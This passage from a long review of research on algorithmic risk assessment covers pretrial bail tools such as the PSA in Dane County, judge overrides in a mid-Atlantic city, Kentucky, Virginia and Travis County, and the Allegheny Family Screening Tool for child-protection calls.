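| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
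| Needless cash bail (false positive) | G − 52.4% | G − 53.1% | −0.7 |

The total of the two kinds of error is just under two percentage points lower with the PSA. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. This calculation cannot give the commissioner's overall error rate in either group without knowing G.

The argument also assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision. This may not have been strictly true in Dane County. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA aloud when he announced his decision. Pretrial staff also used its recommended level of supervision in the even-numbered cases and their own judgement in the odd-numbered ones. Slides by the research organisation MDRC (2023) confirm that caseworkers could see the scores only in the even-numbered cases. If closer supervision kept people out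 of trouble, G would differ between the groups. It probably didn't differ by much, because a separate MDRC study found no evidence that more intensive pretrial supervision improves outcomes.

### Interim results: different people, the same amount of bail

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, using only each person's first arrest. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) explains that a defendant re-enters the trial only after another arrest, which may depend on the earlier bail decision.

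When the commissioner did not see the PSA, the commissioner's decision matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases. With the printout, agreement rose to 75.5%. Much of the agreement without the printout could be chance. In those cases the PSA recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time and the commissioner imposed it 25.2% of the time, and two decision-makers choosing independently at those rates would agree in about 57% of cases.

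The printout barely changed how often the commissioner imposed cash bail, which was 25.2% of cases without it and 25.6% with it. It did change who received it, as the interim report's figures for 2,262 arrests show:

| New-crime score | Signature bonds without PSA | Signature bonds with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 89% |
| 2 | 86% | 92% |
| 3 | 79% | 87% |
| 4 | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 56% | 46% |
| 6 | 41% | 25% |

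When the commissioner saw the scores, he became more lenient with people who had low ones and stricter with people who had high ones, as designers of risk scores hope judges will. But the scores did not make him measurably better at predicting who would be arrested again. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants.

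In an earlier analysis of preliminary data, Imai and colleagues found what they called suggestive evidence that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men, widening an existing gender gap.

### Why the PSA alone can only be bounded

The researchers know what the PSA would have recommended in every case, but because it never decided bail on its own, they don't always know what would have happened if the court had followed its recommendation.

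In 659 of the 943 cases without a printout, the commissioner and the PSA chose the same thing, so any mistakes were common to both and cancel out in a comparison. In another 195, the PSA recommended cash bail but the commissioner gave a signature bond, and the records show who was arrested afterwards. In the remaining 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond but the commissioner imposed cash bail, so the records can't show who would have been arrested after release on a signature bond. The researchers can calculate the comparison twice, assuming first that none of the 89 would have been arrested and then that all of them would have been, and the true result must lie between the two.

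These bounds can still show whether the PSA or the commissioner produced more false positives. Following the PSA would have meant needless cash bail for everyone among the 195 who avoided arrest. The commissioner imposed it needlessly on at most 89 people who would not have faced it under the PSA. If more than 89 of the 195 avoided arrest, the PSA produced more false positives than the commissioner in these cases, whatever the missing outcomes were. The full method narrows the bounds by using both groups and allows for sampling error.

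On that basis, the PSA alone would have produced more false positives than the commissioner, overall and among men and non-white defendants. False negatives generally did not differ significantly. An earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* also reported a significantly higher total error rate for the PSA when the outcome was a missed hearing or a violent offence.

How the commissioner's decisions compare with the PSA's depends on how harmful one considers needless bail, which counts as a false positive. If a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative, the commissioner's decisions were better. Below that ratio the evidence is inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the PSA alone.

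The harshness comes partly from the county's own framework, which officials could make more lenient. But under the best simple rule in the study, the commissioner would follow the PSA only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was set, and this lowered the worst-case error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Showing him the PSA only in the most suitable cases would have cut errors by about one percentage point.

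The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open language model that is now well out of date, the same facts as the PSA. It too recommended needless cash bail more often than the commissioner imposed it. This result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the police statement and the lawyers' arguments.

### Final results

Danser, Greiner and colleagues reported the final results in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The printout had again moved decisions towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, 58% received signature bonds without the PSA and 45% with it. Cash bail of up to $500 rose from 19% to 30%, while higher bail hardly changed, from 23% to 25%.

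These changes in bail had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards, a result that would have astonished Hanson. In the cases with the PSA, 28% of defendants had a new arrest or citation before their case ended, compared with 27% in the cases without it. There was also no significant difference in violent offences, missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

In the December 2019 memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. This was several months before the trial's interim report and four years before its final results. The trial was a serious check on the tool, but its results came too late to inform the county's decision to use the PSA for all of them.

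### Weak prediction or ineffective bail?

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The pattern was similar for new arrests.

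Selective labels weaken that evidence, since high bail may have kept the most worrying people with high scores in jail. The county also made text reminders compulsory in May 2018 for everyone on its monitoring programme. If people with high scores were more likely to be on that programme, the reminders may have reduced the difference further.

In a Fulton County study summarised by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, people with higher PSA scores were significantly more likely to miss court or be arrested again. But a review of pretrial practice by Policy Research Associates found that local policies and populations can affect the accuracy of such tools, so a good result in one county doesn't guarantee one in another. Even a valid score may have given Hanson little new information, as he said that its inputs included most of the factors he already considered important.

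The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. The team estimated that requiring cash bail instead of a signature bond would stop only about 5% of defendants from missing court or committing a new offence, and would not change how the other 95% behaved. Since nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, the estimate rests on statistical assumptions. Some defendants pay their bail and others get it reduced at a later review, which may help explain why the estimate is so low even though a person in jail cannot miss court.

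If the estimate is about right, it can explain the null result even if the score predicts well. Of every 100 defendants with a new-crime score of 5, the printout moved about 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If one in 20 of those 13 would respond to bail, the change prevented less than one failure per 100 defendants. At lower scores, the printout moved people in the opposite direction. A trial of this size could not have detected such a small effect.

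It also changes how to read the error rates in the interim analysis. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have been arrested on a signature bond, even if he would also have been arrested on cash bail. They acknowledge this limitation. A commissioner could score well on this measure while preventing hardly any crime.

A better score might help if the problem was prediction. If the problem was instead that bail did little to get people back to court, even a perfect score would help little as long as the only choice was between a signature bond and cash. The county would then do better to look for something that does get people back.

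### One commissioner who saw half the scores

Hanson heard nearly all the cases, so the trial is mainly evidence of how one judge responded to the tool. More cases before him would have made that evidence more precise, but would not have shown how other judges respond. He was also experienced, heard from two lawyers and was more lenient than the tool. A harsher or less well-informed judge might benefit more from using it.

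Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise a different objection, which is that the trial's analysis assumes the printout in one case does not affect the decision in another. But judges like to be consistent, so one who sees scores in only half of his cases may pay them less attention than one who sees them in every case, or may learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply it to the other half. There is some evidence of the second effect in Dane County, where Hanson said he had become better at guessing the scores he could not see. Either effect would make the two groups of cases look more alike, so the PSA would seem less influential than it would be in regular use.

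Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases but kept the share with a printout at one half. It could therefore detect whether the previous few cases affected a decision, but not whether seeing the score half the time did.

Their model suggests how large the underestimate could be. Suppose a judge's chance of following a recommendation he disagrees with rises in proportion to the share of cases in which he sees the score. Let a be the rise in that chance as the share goes from 0 to 100%, and let ρ be the average gap between the cash bail rate the tool recommends and the judge's own. A trial that shows him the score in half his cases then underestimates the effect on his cash bail rate by a × ρ ÷ 2. In Dane County, ρ was about 11 percentage points. If a were 0.5, the trial would have missed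 an increase of nearly three percentage points in the cash bail rate.

Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate trials with several invented judges. The trial design changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These simulations show what could happen if judges behaved as the model assumes, but they are not evidence that Hanson did. In another version of the model, judges respond less as they see more high-risk warnings, and the usual design then overestimates the effect.

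The objection is a good reason to suspect that the PSA would influence decisions more in everyday use than it did in the trial. It is a weaker reason to think that the trial missed a benefit, because if Hanson had followed the PSA more often, his decisions would have moved closer to recommendations that, on their own, produced more needless cash bail.

Raji and Liu propose randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. This requires many judges, so it would not work in a court where one commissioner hears nearly every case.

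### Utah and other places

Imai and colleagues have also published data from a larger trial in four Utah counties, where they analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges there made the first decision from papers alone, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The researchers randomised people instead of cases, so a judge could not see someone's score in one case and remember it in the next. The same judges still saw scores for some defendants and not others, so Raji and Liu's main objection still applies.

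In Utah, judges were harsher than the recommendations. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it, and release without cash bail rose overall from about 18% to 24%. Whether the PSA is harsh or lenient therefore depends on the local framework and on what judges were doing before.

The additional releases do not seem to have led to much more crime. Combining the paper's figures for each type of decision gives a two-year rearrest rate of about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This is consistent with cash bail deterring few people, but does not test that directly.

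Danser and colleagues promised to check whether their two explanations held at other sites and to report the combined results to Dane County. The lab had also planned trials in two Iowa counties, Polk and Linn. No combined report seems to have appeared yet.

Studies without randomisation are more favourable to the PSA. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after its reforms without an increase in missed hearings or new charges. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research says that most studies of the tool's introduction have found something similar, but it is describing the PSA "combined with other pretrial improvements". Dane County also made other changes around the time it introduced the PSA. In July 2016 it cut the average wait between arrest and first hearing from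 about 65 hours to 48, and in April 2017, the month it introduced the PSA, it began offering defendants text reminders of their court dates. In a simple comparison of the county before and after the PSA, shorter jail stays and fewer missed hearings caused by these changes could have looked like effects of the tool.

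## When judges overrule the score: a US city, Kentucky, Virginia and Travis County

The Dane County trial mostly showed how one commissioner responded to a score. Researchers need many judges with similar caseloads to test whether judges in general know when to depart from a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied such judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025. The paper covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

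The city had developed its own points-based tool. Like the PSA, it scores each defendant on two six-point scales, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, as it is in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, usually with regular check-ins. The judge receives the scores in a report that also includes information the algorithm doesn't use, such as the details of the alleged offence, the defendant's race and address, and any warning from pretrial staff that the defendant threatens a victim. Judges usually decide from this report, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so the researchers had access to most of the information each judge had used.

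Of the people the tool recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail, either because the judge ordered it or because they did not pay bail. Of those it recommended detaining, 54% were released. Recommendations to release were far more common, so slightly more than half of all overrides were harsher than the recommendation.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

Some judges override because they are stricter or more lenient than the officials who set the tool's threshold. Others disagree with the tool about which defendants are risky, and only that disagreement tests their skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores instead:

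effect of discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the algorithm would have released

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive result means the judge's own choices made things worse. A strict judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does gets zero, however often he or she overrides it.

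Court records show the first rate but not the second, because some of those 80 people went to jail. This is the selective labels problem again, and the researchers used the court's way of assigning cases to get around it. About 60 judges rotate through its day and night shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge each person gets is largely chance. Different judges should therefore see similar defendants on average.

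The researchers took everyone whose score was at or below some cut-off. Judges varied in how much of this group they released, and some released nearly everybody. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate if the whole group were released, as the algorithm would do at that cut-off. They repeated this for a series of cut-offs to produce a curve they could compare every judge with.

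The result depends heavily on that line. With no assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of the method extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and makes the assumption most favourable to judges about the remaining defendants. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

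### Nine judges in ten did worse

In the main estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges did better, which is rare field evidence that a judge and a score together can outperform the score alone.

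Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, but this figure is much less certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested if released, so judges were jailing people who were safer on average than those they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points. If the true figure were 16.7%, the rate among jailed defendants would have been about 21%, and judges as a group would have been jailing the riskier people.

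Differences in priorities do not explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. The pattern was similar for each kind of misconduct separately, and 91% of judges did worse when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, so the result does not depend on judges caring more about violence than about missed hearings. Accepting more misconduct in return for racial fairness does not explain the less accurate judges' errors either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk, but they tended to be the more accurate judges.

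### What the better judges did differently

To compare stronger and weaker judges, the researchers classed a judge as weaker only if there was at least a 90% probability that he or she did worse than the algorithm. The stronger group therefore includes some judges who probably did worse than the algorithm.

The groups overrode about equally often, at the same scores and for people with similar records. Years on the bench, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

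The researchers then modelled how each group usually decided, using only facts that the algorithm also had. If the judges had followed these models exactly, both groups would have had almost the same misconduct rate. The stronger judges actually did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the difference came from how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

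Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whom pretrial staff had flagged as a threat, even though those warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, while the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

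The stronger judges used cash bail less often, by about 10 points, and more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment (9 points) or supervision (13 points). Part of their advantage may therefore have come from preventing misconduct, if treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, as well as from predicting it better. The study can't fully separate the two.

Judges' reactions to other people's crimes are the clearest sign of a mistake. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The case gives almost no information about the next defendant, yet weaker judges' release rates were 5.6 percentage points lower over the following four shifts, while stronger judges' rates hardly changed. The additional people detained were mainly those the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct did not detectably drop among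 those still released. The effect had gone by the fourth shift.

### Why a trial can still find nothing

The 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues also compared judges with an algorithm at a fixed release rate, and it found large potential gains from following the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues tried the same type of model in their city, one that builds many small decision trees in sequence and averages their predictions. It reduced misconduct by only 0.4 points more than the city's points table did, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%. Most of the available gain in that city seems to come from weighing a few facts consistently, which a simple tool can do.

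Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This does not contradict the 90% figure, because 20% is a minimum and the two studies count different things. A judge can do worse than an algorithm by being inconsistent, without erring in any particular direction.

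These findings are consistent with the null result in Dane County, because a score can outperform judges without helping them make better decisions. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so their results can't show whether seeing it helped them. Even if they had always followed the tool, misconduct there would have fallen by only 2.4 points. A score that changes only a few decisions would achieve a fraction of that, which is too little for a trial of Dane County's size to detect.

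The Dane County commissioner also did better than the PSA at avoiding needless bail, but in that comparison the PSA recommended cash bail more often than he imposed it. The tool might have looked better at equal rates, or he may have been one of the able minority.

### Kentucky and Virginia: reforms that judges absorbed

Kentucky and Virginia both tried to make judges follow risk scores more often, to keep low-risk people out of jail. In June 2011 a Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and made release without cash bail the default for everyone at low or moderate risk. Virginia had already introduced a sentencing tool statewide in 2002 to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter sentence instead of the jail or prison term that the guidelines recommended. Judges in both states could still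 decline to follow the score.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, compared what the two policies could have achieved with what they did:

| | Kentucky, bail | Virginia, sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the state wanted more of | Release of low- and moderate-risk defendants | Diversion from jail or prison |
| Rate before and after | 63% to 67% | 34% to 33% |
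| Increase if every judge had complied | 37 points | Up to 25% |
| How often the median judge complied | 37% | About 40% |
| Range across judges | Almost never to over 70% | About 20% to almost 70% |

Kentucky's release rate rose slightly after the reform, but within a couple of years it had fallen below its earlier level. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, then drifted back to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime rose along with the extra releases.

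Differences between judges may matter more to a defendant than their average behaviour. In Kentucky, a defendant could face a judge who usually released people at their risk level without cash bail, or one who hardly ever did. The reform was supposed to make decisions more consistent, but someone who read only the statute would not have seen these differences.

### What the recommendation itself changed

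Kentucky's law combined a duty to consider the risk level with a recommendation based on it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Before the law, pretrial staff already added up a defendant's points and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). After June 2011 the calculation stayed the same, but low and moderate cases came with a recommendation not to require money bail.

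That recommendation was ambitious because about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had previously set bail without money ("lenient bail" in Albright's terms) in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

High-risk cases received no new recommendation, so they serve as a comparison group. The use of lenient bail hardly changed for them, but it rose by 15 percentage points from 31% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise could have come from judges who were not told the risk level until the law required it.

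To remove that effect, Albright compared defendants just either side of the cut-off. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those with 14. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, because judges heard 13 described as "moderate" and 14 as "high", and because people with 14 points more often had an earlier felony conviction. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 percentage points after the law.

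The boundary between low and moderate risk gave her a way to estimate how often judges had been hearing the risk level. The recommendation is the same on both sides of it, so any jump there comes from the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases. In percentage points, therefore:

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high"

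Albright calculated that the label has an effect of 0 to 8.1 percentage points, which means the recommendation increased lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14 received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased it by roughly 30 to 40% in marginal cases. The estimate uses less than three months of data from before the law, so the jumps measured in that period are imprecise.

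A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Among people accused of a misdemeanour who had none of the tool's risk factors, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such a person is low risk, so the recommendation must have changed something other than the judge's prediction of risk.

These results are compatible with the disappointing ones in the table. More lenient bail doesn't necessarily mean more releases, because many people who face cash bail pay it and go home. Much of the new leniency probably saved defendants a payment when they would have been released anyway. That still matters to someone who would have had to borrow the money, but it does little to reduce the number of people in jail.

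### A shield against blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. A released defendant who commits a crime is a visible mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can prove it. In her model, a judge requires money when

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance that bail keeps the person in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

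Suppose a judge sees a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance that the defendant could not pay. If the judge puts the blame for a failure at 10 and the harm of jailing someone at 3, the left side is 2 (20% of 10) and the right side is 1.5 (50% of 3), so the judge requires money. Now the legislature recommends release. If the defendant offends, the judge can say the release followed the state's advice, so the expected blame falls to 7. The left side drops to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, although the estimated risk is still 20%.

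A recommendation can also expose judges to blame. Albright cites the backlash in Milwaukee after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics of the district attorney said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A judge who overrides a recommendation to detain takes on blame that would not have existed without the tool, so a harsh recommendation may discourage the lenient overrides that a well-informed judge ought to make.

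Other research also suggests that recommendations themselves influence decisions. Albright cites Hausman's 2024 study of US immigration detention, where officials released about half as many people after the government stopped its risk tool from recommending release, although the predictions changed at the same time. She also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that miscalculated sentencing guideline recommendations still affected sentences. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures.

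Albright's data rule out the idea that recommendations influence judges only by informing them, but don't establish that judges follow them to avoid blame. Kentucky judges may have thought they should defer to the legislature, or may have found it easier to accept a default than to give a reason for refusing it. Blame could also explain some of what Angelova and colleagues treat as poor judgement. Albright suggests that judges who become harsher after a shocking case may be protecting themselves from public scrutiny, without having misjudged the next defendant's risk.

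If following the default protects judges from blame, that protection was too weak for most Kentucky judges, who still refused the default about two-thirds of the time. As a possible explanation, Stevenson and Doleac note that Kentucky's circuit judges must win elections to keep their jobs, while Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature. The jail population fell sharply in New Jersey, where governors who favoured reform appointed the judges, after a bail reform that included a risk tool. That reform also changed much else, so this evidence is only suggestive.

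### When a departure is not a mistake

Virginia's judges paid attention to the score. The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the published version (2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

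Age accounts for much of the disagreement. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they regard young offenders as less culpable. Virginia's judges remained lenient with young defendants despite their high risk, and appeared to use the scores less over time.

A judge can correctly predict that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still override the score because prison seems unjust. Judging these overrides by reoffending alone would count that decision as an error. Angelova and colleagues studied bail partly to avoid this problem, since the law in the city they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Their finding that most overrides do harm therefore doesn't apply to sentencing, where punishment has several legitimate aims. Virginia could have settled part of the conflict when it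 designed the tool by deciding whether youth should count against a defendant.

### Travis County: an effect that lasted two months

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares people booked into jail in Travis County, Texas, just before and just after the county abruptly introduced a risk assessment policy. Few people would have timed their arrest around the change, so the two groups should differ only in whether the policy applied to them.

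Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there was some sign of an increase in non-violent crime. In an earlier version of the paper, Sloan and colleagues found that poor defendants seemed to account for the results, which makes sense if other defendants could have paid for their release under either system.

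Neither effect on judges' decisions lasted more than two months, so ending the evaluation after six weeks would have made the Travis County policy look successful. This kind of comparison is most reliable close to the date of the change, because other things can shift later, but the pattern resembles Kentucky's. Judges may respond to a policy because it is new or because someone is watching, and then return to their usual practice.

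### Rules for overriding

Most courts have given little thought to how judges should use their freedom to depart from a score. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan surveyed judges and found them divided over risk assessment. They also note that criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations on using risk assessment that one would expect in other areas of law.

The mildest remedy is to require judges to record a reason for overriding the score. This works best if the reason has to be a fact the score lacks, such as a hospital stay that caused a missed hearing. A court that collected such reasons for several years could check which ones predicted behaviour and add those to the tool, as Angelova and colleagues suggest for the information that the stronger judges use. But Kentucky already required a reason, and a judge could satisfy the rule by saying "flight risk" on the telephone. A stricter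 rule would deter good overrides as well as bad ones, and judges may write down the most acceptable reason instead of the real one.

Requiring a second person's approval may discourage staff from recommending release. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial staff needed a supervisor's consent before they could advise a judge to depart from the tool. They gave that advice in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Those defendants may have been more dangerous than their scores implied, but the same pattern would appear if nobody wanted to be responsible for a release that went wrong.

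Judges also seldom learn how their decisions turned out, which feedback could address. Angelova and colleagues propose regularly telling judges about the characteristics of people they released who then missed court or were arrested. This feedback would consist entirely of failures, and weaker judges already overreact to vivid failures. No one can send a judge the matching list of people who were jailed needlessly. It would be safer to give judges their release rate, the misconduct rate among the people they released, and the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at the same release rate. Judges could then see that being stricter had not made their decisions more accurate. None of these studies tested either kind of feedback.

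The most ambitious idea is to let only the judges who override well do so. This skill seems to last: Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the earlier and later halves of their cases, after allowing for statistical noise. Identifying which judges have it is much harder. The average judge in the study released about 500 people, and with a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone can move one judge's rate by about three percentage points in either direction, more than the 2.4-point gap between the typical judge and the algorithm. The researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess judges one by one.

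There is also no easy proxy for a judge's skill at overriding the score. Experience did not predict skill, and excluding former police officers would be crude and probably unlawful. APPR's advice to limit overrides might encourage a cap on their number, but a cap would restrict strong and weak judges equally, because both groups overrode about as often. Override counts may be more informative in other settings. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who frequently overrode a recruitment test ended up with worse employees.

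Unequal discretion would also be hard to defend to the people it affects. Two defendants with the same record and the same hospital letter might appear before different judges, only one of whom is allowed to act on the letter. The other defendant's lawyer would have a strong argument that nobody had really heard the case.

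## Child protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

Since August 2016, child protection staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. They need a supervisor's approval not to investigate a family with a high score, so this default is harder to override than Kentucky's, which judges could set aside by saying a few words on the telephone.

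The county's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and staff cannot investigate them all. A wrong decision can put a family through a needless investigation (a false positive) or end in a child's death (a false negative).

### From a teacher's call to a default

Suppose a teacher reports that a boy of five keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report of abuse, but this one alleges neglect, so a call screener has to decide whether to send an investigator. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the process in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The screener reads the allegation and can look up the family in a data warehouse that links records from many county services.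 Screeners could already do this before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to use the records, and the county couldn't check whether they had looked.

The screener then runs the tool, which draws on linked records about everyone named in the report, including the boy's parents and siblings. The records cover earlier contact with child protection, the courts, jail and other county systems. The tool doesn't use race. For each child in the home, it estimates how likely a court is to order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates, and converts the estimate into a risk score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, and sometimes not even that:

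| Household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", no number | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves closing the report |
| Score of 12 or less, with no child aged 6 or under | "Low Risk Protocol", no number | Close the report, though the screener can still choose to investigate |
| Any other | The score | None |

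The low-risk protocol dates from November 2018 and initially covered only 4% of reports. The table gives the cut-offs that the county adopted in October 2019.

Because the boy is five, the low-risk protocol cannot apply to his family. If the score is 19, perhaps because a court removed his older sister some years ago, the default is an investigation. The teacher may have told the screener that the man who hurt the sister has since left the home, but the screener can close the report only if a supervisor agrees that this is reason enough. If the investigation goes ahead, an investigator from another office visits the family without seeing the score. The investigator has 60 days to decide whether the family needs help or, in the worst cases, whether to ask a court to remove the boy.

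### Predicting removal in place of harm

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts a child's removal from home, which is a decision by officials and a court. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal is a proxy, a recorded outcome used in place of harm itself, much as the PSA uses arrests in place of crimes. Agencies use a proxy because most maltreatment goes unrecorded. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, explain that the developers of a similar tool in Colorado chose removal because it was one of the firmer signs of severe concern in the agency's data.

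A tool can predict a proxy perfectly and still mislead. If courts removed only children who had suffered serious harm, then in any group:

share removed = share seriously harmed × share of harmed children whom the courts remove

Suppose that 10% of the reported children in each of two neighbourhoods suffer serious harm. Courts remove half of those children in the first neighbourhood and 80% in the second, perhaps because investigators visit the second more often. The removal rates are then 5% and 8%. A tool perfectly calibrated to removals would rate reported children in the second neighbourhood as 60% riskier, even though the rates of harm are equal, and checking its predictions against removals would not reveal the error.

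Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan by Baron and colleagues, who found that reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A tool trained on decisions like those would learn part of this racial difference even without race as an input.

The proxy does track real harm to children. In Colorado, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits for conditions linked to maltreatment, and the developers had no access to hospital records when they built the tool. The Colorado tool's AUC was 0.76, against 0.72 for Allegheny's, so both were close to the pretrial tools. But even a child with the top score in Colorado had only a 48% chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 15 had a 14% chance. The screen displayed these probabilities, yet staff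 seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score, which makes it easy to mistake "20 out of 20" for near-certain danger.

The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, but screeners told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they concentrate on the child's age and the allegation to judge whether the child is likely to be safe. A child may be safe now and still be likely to enter foster care later, so a screener who disagrees with the score has not necessarily made a mistake.

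### When the tool displayed wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the tool was found to have been calculating some of its inputs wrongly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether staff can recognise a bad score. Deliberately showing staff false scores to test this would be unethical.

Faulty database queries had returned zeros, so a parent with several earlier reports might have appeared to have none. The researchers recalculated the inputs for calls up to December 2017 and compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Some inputs differed for reasons other than the faulty queries, such as a later change in who the agency thought had harmed the child. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

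Staff investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked for a default investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The gap between correct and mistaken marks must be slightly larger than nine points, because the 66% includes the mistakes. Staff still followed most of the mistaken marks, and since they investigated about 45% of reports overall, a wrongly marked family was more likely than average to be investigated. However, many of these families may have had fairly high correct scores too.

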